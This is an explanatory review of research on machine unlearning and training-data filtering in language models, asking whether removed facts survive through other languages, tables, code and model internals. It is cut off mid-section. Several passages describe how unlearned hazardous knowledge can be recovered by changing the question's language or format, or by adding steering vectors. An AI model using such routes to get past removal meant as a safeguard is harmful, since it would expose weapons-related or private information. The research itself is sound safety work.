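# Facts that survive removal from language models through other languages, code and structured data

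## What does it mean for a fact to survive removal?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns from a huge collection of documents in many languages, including web pages, books, code and database exports. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and the facts in the documents end up spread across them, so nobody can simply look one up and delete it. Developers who want a model without a particular fact can leave documents out of the training data (filtering) or alter the model after training (unlearning).

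A fact survives removal when the model can still state it afterwards. Sometimes the removal missed a copy, such as a Russian web page or a row in a table. In other cases the removal covered every copy and the model stopped answering the usual English question, but its weights still held the answer.

Privacy law prompted the first work on removal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Researchers commonly take the article to cover trained models too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as still under debate. Either way, a person gains little from a deletion that works in English but fails in Spanish. Copyright owners also ask for removal, but US copyright protects a work's expression, not its facts, so surviving passages and characters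 concern them more than surviving facts.

Removal needs to be most thorough when the knowledge is hazardous. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning weapons-related knowledge so that a user who gets past a model's refusals still can't obtain it. That protection fails if the user can recover the knowledge by changing the language or format of the question.

### One fact, five documents

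Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The same fact can appear in many documents that have hardly a word in common. Take an invented novelist, Keto Varamidze, whose birthplace is the Georgian city of Kutaisi:

| Form | How the birthplace appears |
|---|---|
| English sentence | Keto Varamidze was born in Kutaisi. |
| Russian sentence | Кето Варамидзе родилась в Кутаиси. |
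| Wikidata triple | (Keto Varamidze, place of birth, Kutaisi) |
| Table row | Varamidze, Keto; novelist; 1961; Kutaisi |
| Python dictionary | `{"name": "Keto Varamidze", "birthplace": "Kutaisi"}` |

A search for "Varamidze was born in" finds the first of these and misses the other four. The Russian sentence is in a different alphabet. Wikidata, the public database that supplies structured data to Wikipedia, stores codes instead of names (place of birth is P19), so a raw export of the triple may contain no readable words. In the table, only a column heading, perhaps hundreds of rows higher up, marks Kutaisi as a birthplace.

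Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, supply the means to state the difference between a fact and its documents exactly. They start from an existing measure, the memorization score of a training example $i$ in a dataset $D$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on } D] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on } D \text{ without } i]$$

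Suppose a model trained on all five versions and could transfer the birthplace freely between them. Leaving out only the English sentence would then change almost nothing, so its score would be close to zero. The same would be true of each other version, yet leaving out all five would remove the fact. A companion measure, cross-influence, gives the effect of one example on the answer to a different one, such as the effect of the Russian sentence on a question in English. Assuming free transfer means assuming that cross-influence is high between every pair of versions, and only experiments can show whether it is.

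Triantafillou and colleagues separate two goals that most papers call "unlearning". "Untraining" undoes the effect of a list of examples, $S$, and its ideal result is a model trained on everything except $S$. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, removes whatever the examples in $S$ represent. Its ideal result is a model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, the set of all examples that express the same thing, listed or not. The two goals coincide when $S$ contains every such example. If $S$ holds only the English sentence about Varamidze, a perfectly untrained model may still answer "Kutaisi", and by the standard of untraining it should.

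### Filtering, unlearning and the search for documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. They had another language model compile a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the whole training collection for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main collection contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A small classifier could review the rest and keep the harmless ones, but in the strictest version they skipped this review and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the main collection. They then trained models from scratch on the remaining data.

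The filtered models did poorly on questions about the unwanted topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, although they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. The filter checks documents one at a time, and it keeps a fact out only if it removes enough of the documents that convey it.

Filtering data after a deletion request means retraining the model from scratch, which few developers can afford to do even once. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute. It starts with the trained model and a forget set, the examples whose effect should disappear. It usually also uses a retain set, examples on which the model should perform as before. The standard for success is a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set. Many researchers call this retraining the gold standard, but Bogen and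 colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks because retraining removes only the data that somebody has identified.

Both approaches therefore need a list of documents, which fact tracing tries to produce. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used 1.2 million fact triples and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact. It compared BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with TrackStar, a new method that uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each training example pushed the model towards its answer. BM25 was better at finding documents that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding documents that influenced the model's answer. Some of the documents TrackStar found did not state the fact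 but reinforced expectations about a name, a common entity or a type of relation.

A developer removing a birthplace will start with the documents that state it, but the model's answer may depend on others, so the developer could reasonably want a list of either kind. Chang and colleagues trained their models only on English text, so they did not test whether an English search would find a Russian sentence.

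Careful record-keeping can replace part of the search for training data to forget. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a system that tracks the source of each training record and turns a withdrawal request into a forget set. In its test on a small model fine-tuned on questions from Chinese Wikipedia, every unlearning run made the model worse at predicting text it was supposed to retain.

### How the common methods unlearn

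The recurring methods in this literature all continue training the model with a changed objective. Most use $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$.

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It lowers the probability of the correct answer instead of raising it, so "Kutaisi" becomes less and less likely as the answer to a question about Varamidze's birthplace. The objective has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that an answer the model has already lost can continue to change the weights just as strongly, until the model produces gibberish.

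**Gradient difference** combines gradient ascent on the forget set, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, with ordinary training on the retain set, which moves the model back towards its old performance.

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimizes the following loss, averaged over the forget set:

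$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Once the probability of an answer has fallen far below its starting value, the ratio is close to zero and the push fades. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon that happens, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

**SimNPO** drops the comparison with the original model and averages the log-probability over the length of the answer. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because NPO gave answers the original model had memorized only weakly weight that should have gone to those it had memorized well.

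**Preference training towards "I don't know"** teaches the model to prefer a refusal over the true answer to the same question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard technique for this kind of training, as its main method. Because the objective rewards refusing, a model could learn to refuse without losing the fact.

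**RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activity on the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as a controlled disturbance within a short run of layers. Li and colleagues described a method of this type called CUT. They shifted the activity that hazardous text produces at one layer, using the difference between prompts that call the model a novice and prompts that call it an expert, and kept activity on ordinary text close to its original state. The accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on their biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%.

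Each of these objectives takes its target as text, either a question with an answer or a passage, and none has a term for the fact itself. Forgetting can reach the Russian sentence or the Python dictionary only because the model processes them partly with the same weights as the English question. It can fail to reach even a reworded version of the target. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss experiments in which models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target sequence but still produced paraphrases of it.

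### Invented authors as a clean test

Researchers have tested most of these methods on one benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance, because an early version without them produced authors who were too similar, mostly born in the 1970s and with book titles that often included "shadows" and "whispers". The experimenter first fine-tunes a model, meaning trains an already trained model further, on all 4,000 pairs. The experimenter then tries to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest.

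TOFU uses invented authors, which avoids a problem that arises with real ones. Nobody can list every document about a well-known novelist in a web-sized collection, so nobody can be sure of having removed them all or say what a model without them would answer. TOFU's facts enter the model at a known point from a known set of question-answer pairs, so $S$ equals $S^{\text{full}}$ in the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues. Producing the retain-only model also takes little compute, since the experimenter only has to repeat the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors.

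Maini and colleagues tested four methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and training on "I don't know" answers. When the methods were used to remove facts about two authors, a statistical test still easily distinguished every resulting model from the retain-only model. With larger forget sets, the models closest to the retain-only model were unusable. NPO later did considerably better on the same benchmark.

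A drawback of this clean setup is that a fact taught in a short final round of training from 20 tidy question-answer pairs may be stored differently in the weights from one that a model learned over months of general training, in many wordings and several languages. Maini and colleagues also give the experimenter the forget set, and they acknowledge that finding it is a separate problem in practice. *ICCU* (2026) explains that the subject matter of WMDP, Li and colleagues' benchmark of weapons-related questions, overlaps with what models learn in general training, so researchers can apply unlearning to an ordinary model without teaching it anything first. However, they usually lack a retain-only model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models come close to filling that gap, and the team offers them for that purpose.

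### Copies in the data and knowledge in the weights

Suppose a developer unlearns the English sentence about Varamidze and the model still answers "Kutaisi". Comparing it with a retain-only model can show why. If the retain-only model also answers "Kutaisi", the fact probably appears elsewhere in the training data, perhaps in the Russian sentence. The unlearning method may then have worked perfectly on a forget set that left out that copy. If the retain-only model can't give the answer, the unlearned model has kept something in its weights from the forget set.

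Bogen and colleagues give an example of the first kind from image generation. CommonCanvas, a model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can produce recognizable images of Mickey Mouse, although its training data included none of Disney's own images. The data did include people's personal photographs of the character.

But a correct answer from the retain-only model does not prove that a copy exists. Varamidze's surname has a typically Georgian ending, so a model that was not trained on the name could guess a Georgian city and sometimes be right. TOFU has the same property, since its authors' names were meant to fit their birthplaces. The fair baseline is therefore the retain-only model's score, not zero, because that score already includes lucky guesses and inferences from other data. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) measures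 residual access from this baseline, with the retain-only model at 0 and the model before unlearning at 1.

When knowledge remains in the weights, unlearning may have erased part of the fact or only suppressed it, blocking its output while leaving it stored. The difference matters most when outsiders can download and modify the model. Xiang and colleagues conclude that suppression better describes what they saw, because they could reverse much of the forgetting by adjusting the model's internal activity, without new training.

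Some experiments teach a model a fact in a language other than English, or from a table or program, and then question it in English prose. They show whether a copy of the fact that filtering left in the data could have taught it to the model. Studies of what filters and tracing miss are also relevant, because a copy does harm only if it escapes removal and the model learns the fact from it.

Evidence on the weights comes from experiments in which researchers teach a model a known set of facts, make it unlearn them, and then test for them in a different way. Xiang and colleagues and Skow and colleagues do this across languages, and much of their work uses invented authors. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) varies the format of the question instead, but it uses famous people such as Stephen King. The models had presumably been trained on facts about him in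 many forms before the experiment, and no version of those models trained without such facts is available for comparison.

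## Can a model recall in English a fact it learned in another language?

Russian documents about Keto Varamidze that a filter misses can help a model answer questions in English only if the model can recall in one language what it learned in another. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Experiments have found some transfer into English, but recall is usually much weaker than in the language of the original documents. Recall also depends heavily on the language the model has to answer in.

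### Teaching invented facts in one language

Xiang and colleagues ran the most direct test as the first stage of their unlearning experiments. They translated TOFU's questions and answers into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on each version and asked every copy the same questions in all the languages. A second language model compared each answer with the correct one and gave a high score only if each implied the other. Human annotators agreed with its judgements 89% of the time. The researchers repeated part of the experiment once with Gemma2-9B, a slightly larger open model.

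| Taught language | Qwen, asked in that language | Qwen, asked in English | Gain for Qwen when told to answer the English question in the taught language | Gemma, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82 | 8 | +11 | 14 |
| German | 90 | 16 | +33 | 53 |
| Russian | 95 | 12 | +20 | 24 |
| Turkish | 99 | 11 | +33 | 19 |

All scores are out of 100. They cover only the few authors that the researchers later unlearned, but Qwen's English scores for the other authors were similar, between 8 and 14.

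A score of 8 or 16 is hard to interpret because Xiang and colleagues give no score on this scale for a model that was never taught the facts. For the untaught Qwen, they report only word overlap, which was 0.44 out of 1. That number can't serve as a baseline because TOFU's answers repeat much of the question, so a model can match many of the words without knowing the fact. The overlap measure also agreed with human judgement on only 66% of English answers.

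All four copies of Qwen started from the same untaught model, so their scores allow a rough estimate of transfer. If teaching the model in Chinese did not make its English answers worse, the untaught model would have scored 8 at most, and the copy taught in German gained at least a few points from transfer. Most of the Chinese-taught copy's English score could still come from guessing, helped by names that hint at a birthplace.

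Gemma's result for German is too high for this explanation. The copy taught the facts only in German scored 53 on English questions, while the copy taught in Chinese scored 14. German and English share an alphabet and many words, which probably helps, but Turkish also uses the Latin alphabet and transferred poorly. The copy taught in Russian scored 62 in German and only 24 in English, so transfer is not always strongest into English.

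Learning facts in several other languages didn't enable Qwen to recall them well in English either. Xiang and colleagues taught it the same facts in Chinese, German and Russian together, and it scored between 85 and 93 in those languages. In English, it scored 27 on facts about the authors due for unlearning and 25 on facts about the other authors.

### Changing only the language of the answer

Qwen could recall more of what it had learned than its English answers suggested. Xiang and colleagues kept the question in English and added an instruction to answer in the taught language. For the copy taught in German, the instruction was written in German and asked for an answer only in German. That copy's score rose by 33 points, from 16 to roughly 49. The copy taught in Chinese gained the least, 11 points.

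The model could therefore find many of the facts from an English question, and part of the difficulty was stating them in English. Asking in English and checking only the English answer is a weak test of whether a fact has been deleted, because a user can ask for the answer in German and translate it.

Skow and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned three families of small open models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3, in 27 languages, one language at a time, and questioned them in 174 combinations of language and script. They describe each test by its route, meaning the language of the question and the language of the answer. At this stage, they supplied the correct answer piece by piece and measured the probability the model gave to each next piece, rather than marking the model's own answers.

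Unlike Xiang and colleagues, they subtracted the probability the same model gave before it learned the facts. The average gain was 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the taught language, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were. The last figure ranged from 0.03 for the Llama family to 0.14 for Aya.

These averages understate the risk for English. Of the 174 combinations, 101 are low-resource languages, which have little training text, and the models handle many of them badly. English was the best question language when the answer stayed in the taught language, with gains of 0.64 to 0.66 in the three families. When both question and answer were in English, the gain was 0.25 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama. Both gains are well over twice the average for other languages, but less than a third of the gain on the taught route.

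The measured gains probably overstate the transfer of facts. Fine-tuning on TOFU teaches a model how the answers are phrased, which raises the probability of a correct answer even about an author who was not in the fine-tuning data. A retain-only model would be a stricter baseline because it would have learned the phrasing too. Supplying the earlier part of the answer may also help a model continue a sentence it has memorized. But this can't fully explain the large gains with taught-language answers, since Qwen also improved in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, where it had to write the answer itself.

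### How often a fact appears in the training data

Both experiments added facts to models that had finished pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from its main collection of documents. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how facts spread during this phase. They used OLMo-7B, which learned from mostly English documents, because its developers published its training data and snapshots of the model at many stages.

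The researchers asked OLMo about 1,197 real facts in 12 languages. The facts covered 12 relations, including capitals, continents, religions and birthplaces. For each fact and language, they counted the documents that contained both the subject and the object, such as the Chinese names for France and Paris. In the last snapshot, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93 across all languages. The relationship was already strong after 30,000 of the 400,000 training steps.

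This suggests that the number of copies left after filtering matters a great deal. A model is more likely to recall a fact in Russian if the fact remains in thousands of Russian documents than if it remains in ten. The correlation is a weaker guide to any particular fact. Liu and colleagues also looked for the frequency cut-off in each language that best predicted recall, assuming that OLMo would recall every fact at or above the cut-off and no others. The table gives their results for six languages. It leaves out facts whose names are spelled the same way in another of the languages, because the counts for those facts mix documents from both.

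| Language | Facts tested | Facts recalled | Cut-off (documents) | Recalled although below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1,197 | 210 | 3,485 | 209 |
| Chinese | 1,192 | 313 | 502 | 296 |
| Russian | 1,084 | 336 | 201 | 319 |
| Turkish | 1,057 | 396 | 3,068 | 369 |
| French | 943 | 570 | 19 | 134 |
| English | 914 | 747 | 108 | 7 |

The frequency rule was correct for 83% of the Arabic facts, but this is almost no better than always predicting that OLMo would fail in Arabic. The frequency rule made 988 correct predictions, and always predicting failure gives 987. In each of the six languages, the frequency rule beats the better of "always recalled" and "never recalled" by less than two percentage points, if at all. Part of the strong overall correlation may arise because English has both the highest counts and the best recall.

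The last column contains the possible cases of transfer. Liu and colleagues attribute these rare but correctly recalled facts mainly to English, where the same facts were usually common. If they are right, transfer accounts for nearly everything OLMo could recall in Arabic, but that is only 209 of 1,197 facts. As further evidence, they found that OLMo's internal activity on a question and on its English version was more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong.

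Two other explanations could account for some of the cases. The cut-off for "rare" is high enough to include an Arabic fact that appears in 3,000 documents, even though OLMo could well have learned it from Arabic text. The cases also cluster in relations with few possible answers, especially continent and religion, and a model that guesses a country's continent will often be right. Languages in non-Latin scripts also had cases among musical instruments and manufacturers, where names often carry over from English, while languages in the Latin script had cases in a wider range of relations, including citizenship. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that separating the causes would require changing the training data, which they did not do.

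### From a country's own language into English

Like most research on transfer in ordinary pretrained models, the OLMo study examines whether a model can recall in other languages facts it learned in English. Removing English documents raises the reverse question. The study provides little evidence on this, since only seven English facts were below the cut-off and still recalled. OLMo's training data contained so much English that few facts were common in another language but rare in English.

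Local facts are a better test of whether a model can recall in English what it learned in another language. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models with roughly 800 questions about cities, artists, politicians, festivals and landmarks, each with a country as its answer. They translated each question into 13 languages and linked each language to one country, such as Arabic to Saudi Arabia and Nepali to Nepal. Several of the models could say in Arabic, but not in English, that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia.

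All 14 open models made more mistakes when the question was not in the language linked to the country. Llama-3-70B, the most accurate, was wrong 2.4% of the time in the linked language and 9.9% in other languages. Gemma-2-2B was wrong 10% and 46% of the time, respectively. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, although the model families differed in training as well as size.

The result closest to the English case comes from grouping the questions by language. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked in English, Chinese, French or Japanese, the average error rate was 3.8% for facts about the language's own country and 29.8% for facts about other countries. The models answered most of the questions about other countries correctly, but the scores don't show how they learned the answers, because their training data may have included English pages about Mumbai or a Nepali politician.

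The gap may also overstate how much knowledge stays confined to one language. A model that tends to answer "Saudi Arabia" to questions in Arabic would do well on the linked questions without knowing anything about the people in them. In other cases the model seems to have misread the subject's name, which doesn't show that the fact itself was unavailable. For example, Llama-3-70B placed Dijon in France when asked in English but confused the city with Rio de Janeiro when asked in Hindi.

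### Pretraining on facts that appear in one language only

Researchers have to control a model's training from the beginning to determine where it learned a fact. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, did this by training tiny models of about 2 million weights on two artificial languages. The training data gave the cities and years in which invented people were born or died. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The models recalled the one-language facts almost perfectly in the original language, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data.

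Models were better at recalling facts that appeared in only one language when more of the other facts appeared in both. In one comparison, a model recalled every fact across languages when 30% of the facts appeared in both, but a model with 8% did not. The documents that remain after filtering can therefore help a model recall facts they don't mention. For example, biographies of thousands of other people in both English and Russian could make it easier for a model to answer an English question about Varamidze when it learned about Varamidze only from Russian documents.

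Transfer was worse when the language of a sentence was easy to recognize and gave a clue to the answer. Spanish cities appear more often in Spanish text than in German text, for example, so a model can improve its early guesses by treating the two languages separately. Blum and colleagues tested this by adding new facts until each city and year appeared equally often in both languages. Accuracy across languages was higher than when they added the same facts in a way that made the imbalance worse, even when no fact was stated in both languages. One of their models transferred years perfectly but not cities. Kutaisi probably appears much more often in Georgian or Russian text than in English text, so a birthplace like it may be among the harder facts to transfer.

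These models had a large advantage over a real model reading Russian because names, cities and years looked the same in both artificial languages. They never had to connect "Kutaisi" with "Кутаиси".

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues removed most of that advantage by using real languages in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026). They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic, or English and Russian, and mixed in documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They divided the facts into 16 groups, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 appearances in each language, so some facts appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English.

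After training, they gave the models multiple-choice questions about each fact in both languages and estimated how much a document in either language had helped. They fitted a straight-line formula to the results for all the facts:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx c + s\,n_{\text{same}} + t\,n_{\text{other}}$$

Here $n_{\text{same}}$ is the number of times a fact appeared in the language of the question, $n_{\text{other}}$ is the number of times in the other language, and $c$ is a constant. The coefficient $s$ is the accuracy gained from one more appearance in the language of the question, and $t$ is the gain from one more in the other language. Their measure of transfer is $100 \times t/s$. It would be 100% if a Russian document raised accuracy on an English question as much as an English document did, and 0% if it didn't raise accuracy at all.

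The result, averaged over both directions, was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million weights. A model with 7 billion weights reached 5.9%. At the rate for Russian, 1,000 Russian documents about Varamidze would help with an English question about as much as 19 English documents. This conversion is rough because the formula assumes that each appearance of a fact helps equally, while the first few actually help more than later ones. The average also doesn't show whether transfer into English differs from transfer out of it.

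Gaber and colleagues traced much of the problem to tokens, the numbered words or parts of words that a model receives as input. Most Arabic tokens never occur in English. To isolate this difference, the researchers made a second copy of English in which every token had a new number. The two copies had the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies, yet facts did not transfer between them at all, even in a 7-billion-weight model. When the researchers made matching tokens share half of their internal representation, transfer rose to 82.7%, compared with only 8.6% when the tokens shared a fifth.

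These figures are far below the best results from fine-tuning, such as Gemma's 53 in English after lessons in German. The scales differ, and so does the training. Qwen and Gemma could already work in many languages before they learned the invented facts. Gaber and colleagues trained their models less and kept translations of the same document out of their English and Arabic data, whereas real web collections contain translated pages. Given what Blum and colleagues found about facts stated in both languages, a large commercial model could transfer much more. None of these studies removed the English documents about real facts from a large multilingual collection, retrained the model and then asked about those facts in English.

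Better multilingual training could also help a model use the copies of a fact that a filter misses. Two common techniques, mixing languages within a document and training the model to process translations alike, left transfer between English and Arabic at 2.5% or less. Gaber and colleagues then replaced Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents before the model read them, which raised transfer to as much as 12.6%. A developer who used this method to improve a model's Arabic would also make each Arabic document the filter missed about 14 times as useful as before, relative to an English one, for answering a question in English.

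## Do languages share one stored copy of a fact?

Xiang and colleagues found that a model taught facts in German could answer many English questions about them, provided it answered in German. One explanation is that the model stores each fact once, can reach it from a question in either language, and then has trouble putting the answer into English. But separate copies for each language could also explain the low transfer in other experiments. Erasing a single shared copy would remove the fact from every language, while erasing one of several copies would leave the others.

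Researchers can't tell where a fact is stored by inspecting the weights, so they study the model's internal activity as it answers. Their experiments suggest that the model processes questions in different languages through a largely shared middle stage before it chooses a word in the answer language. But similar activity doesn't prove that the same weights store the fact, and some experiments suggest that the model keeps separate copies for different languages.

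### From question to answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the information computed so far. The layer updates the hidden state through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and through an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which adds information based on the token's own hidden state. Studies have repeatedly linked stored facts to the MLPs. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

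According to an account that researchers first worked out for English, a model given the prompt "The capital of Canada is" uses its early layers to add facts about Canada to the hidden state of "Canada". The final token, "is", collects the relation from the words before it. Later layers then extract the object, Ottawa, from those facts about Canada.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) examined this process across languages in two older open models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. About 90% of LLaMA2's training data was in English, compared with 31% of BLOOM's. The researchers compared the final token's hidden states for the same fact in two languages, for two facts with the same relation (such as the capitals of Canada and Spain), and for two facts with different relations.

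In LLaMA2, hidden states for different relations diverged at around layer 9, which suggests that the model was processing the relation. States for different capitals began to diverge at layer 12, while states for the same capital in two languages stayed similar until layer 28. Wang and colleagues therefore divide recall into three stages: the model processes the relation, retrieves the object in a form the languages share, and converts it into a word in the answer language. BLOOM went through the same stages, with retrieval at layers 15 to 19.

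The shared form favours some languages over others. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step to an earlier hidden state to show which tokens are already most likely. In LLaMA2's middle and upper layers, these tokens were mostly English, even when the question was in Chinese. In BLOOM, they came from a mixture of languages, mainly those written in the Latin alphabet. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons, the individual units of an MLP, that take part in the conversion stage by shifting content from the shared form towards a particular output language.

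### Moving a question between languages

Activation patching tests whether a model uses what two similar hidden states have in common, which similarity alone doesn't establish. Researchers run the model on one prompt, copy a hidden state from a chosen layer, and insert it at the same layer while the model processes another prompt. If the answer changes, the later layers must have used information in the inserted state.

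In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched three multilingual models with 3.7 to 9 billion weights, copying the final token's hidden state from an English prompt into other prompts. They used only facts that the model normally recalled correctly. The table illustrates the answers that two of the models, XGLM and EuroLLM, often gave after patching in the middle layers.

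| English prompt | Prompt that received its hidden state | Answer | What the hidden state carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not yet the object |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es ("France's official language is") | París, in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the answer language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es ("Germany's capital is") | Berlin, in English | The relation and the answer language, but not yet the object |

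The two Spanish examples come from different layers. The relation reaches the final token first, and the answer language follows just before the model extracts the object. In the third model, mT5, which has a different design, the relation and the language seemed to arrive at about the same time.

The prompt about Germany is the most informative about storage. A hidden state from an English prompt extracted Germany's capital from what the model had gathered while reading the Spanish word "Alemania", so the model must have represented the capital in a form that questions in both languages could use. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the subject and relation are largely language-independent, while the extraction of the answer is language-specific. But the experiment can't show whether the same weights added the information about the capital to "Germany" and to "Alemania".

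Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, mixed hidden states instead of replacing one with another, and they used larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. They supposed that the hidden state for a question about a capital is the sum of a part for the answer and a part for the language, for example in English and Dutch:

$$h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}$$

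$$h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

If they then take a share $\alpha$ of the Dutch state and $1-\alpha$ of the English one, the mixture still contains the whole answer, and only the language varies:

$$h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

The results mostly fitted this prediction. Accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between the model's accuracy in the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. This is only limited evidence for a single copy, because if a model had already retrieved Ottawa from two separate copies before the mixing, a blend of the two correct answers would probably still be correct. Schut and colleagues also found that facts in different languages depend on roughly the same layers, but one layer of a model with 70 billion weights has hundreds of millions of them, so it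 could easily hold separate copies.

Another of their experiments confirms that the shared form leans towards English. They tried to make models write about a chosen topic by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the hidden states. Vectors derived from English sentences worked better than those derived from the language the model was writing in. How strongly the shared form leans towards English varies between models. When writing Mandarin, Gemma-2-27B passed through an English equivalent for 71% of words, compared with 41% for Aya-23-35B, whose developers trained it on 23 languages.

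### Why questions in other languages fail

A model that knows a fact in English can still get it wrong in Chinese, even though the languages share much of the process. Wang and colleagues studied such errors. In the middle layers, the correct answer rose towards the top of the model's ranking, much as it did when the model succeeded, and a wrong answer overtook it only during conversion. For example, when they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the middle layers favoured "Ottawa" but the model answered "Toronto".

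They then replaced the last layers with a linear function, fitted separately for each language on questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. The hidden state therefore already contained some of the missing answers, and the final layers had lost them.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced a smaller share of errors to conversion. It studied one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens showed that the model had found the correct English answer by about layer 21 but then failed to convert it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first.

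Wang and colleagues selected facts that the model could recall in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every error, presumably including errors on facts the model did not know in any language. Lu and colleagues' 78.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model fails to recall a known fact in another language.

Some of the earlier failures look like problems of access. When a model answers an English question about a country's religion, a word such as "religion" often ranks first in the middle layers before the answer does. Lu and colleagues saw this at layer 16 for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. They strengthened this step by adding a vector derived from prompts that included worked examples. A second vector, the average difference between translation prompts and factual questions, helped the model convert its internal English answers into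 the prompt's language. Used alone, it raised the share of correct internal answers that were successfully converted from 39.6% to 67.7%.

Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points across five languages. Lu and colleagues used the same vectors for every question and language, so the vectors could not have supplied the individual answers. The model already had the knowledge but had failed to retrieve it or express it when asked in other languages. Vectors like these might also recover a fact that unlearning has only suppressed.

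### Evidence for separate copies

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, found much less sharing in multilingual BERT, a small, older model trained to fill in blanks in Wikipedia text from 103 languages. For each fact the model completed correctly, they identified the 50 neurons whose activity differed most from their activity on other facts with the same relation. They then scored the overlap between these sets across 30 languages, from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (identical sets). The average was 0.24, so two languages typically shared about 19 of the 50 neurons.

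How much the neurons overlapped between languages depended on the fact. For the city where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German used similar neurons, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs used different neurons. A model could therefore have several copies of a fact, each shared by a group of related languages.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the facts into three types. They called a fact independent if the model used different neurons for it in different languages. If the neurons were similar, they checked whether the fact appeared in each language's Wikipedia by searching for passages that contained both its subject and object. They called the fact shared if it appeared, because the model could have learned it separately in each language and then merged the versions. Otherwise they called it transferred, because the model had presumably learned it from another language.

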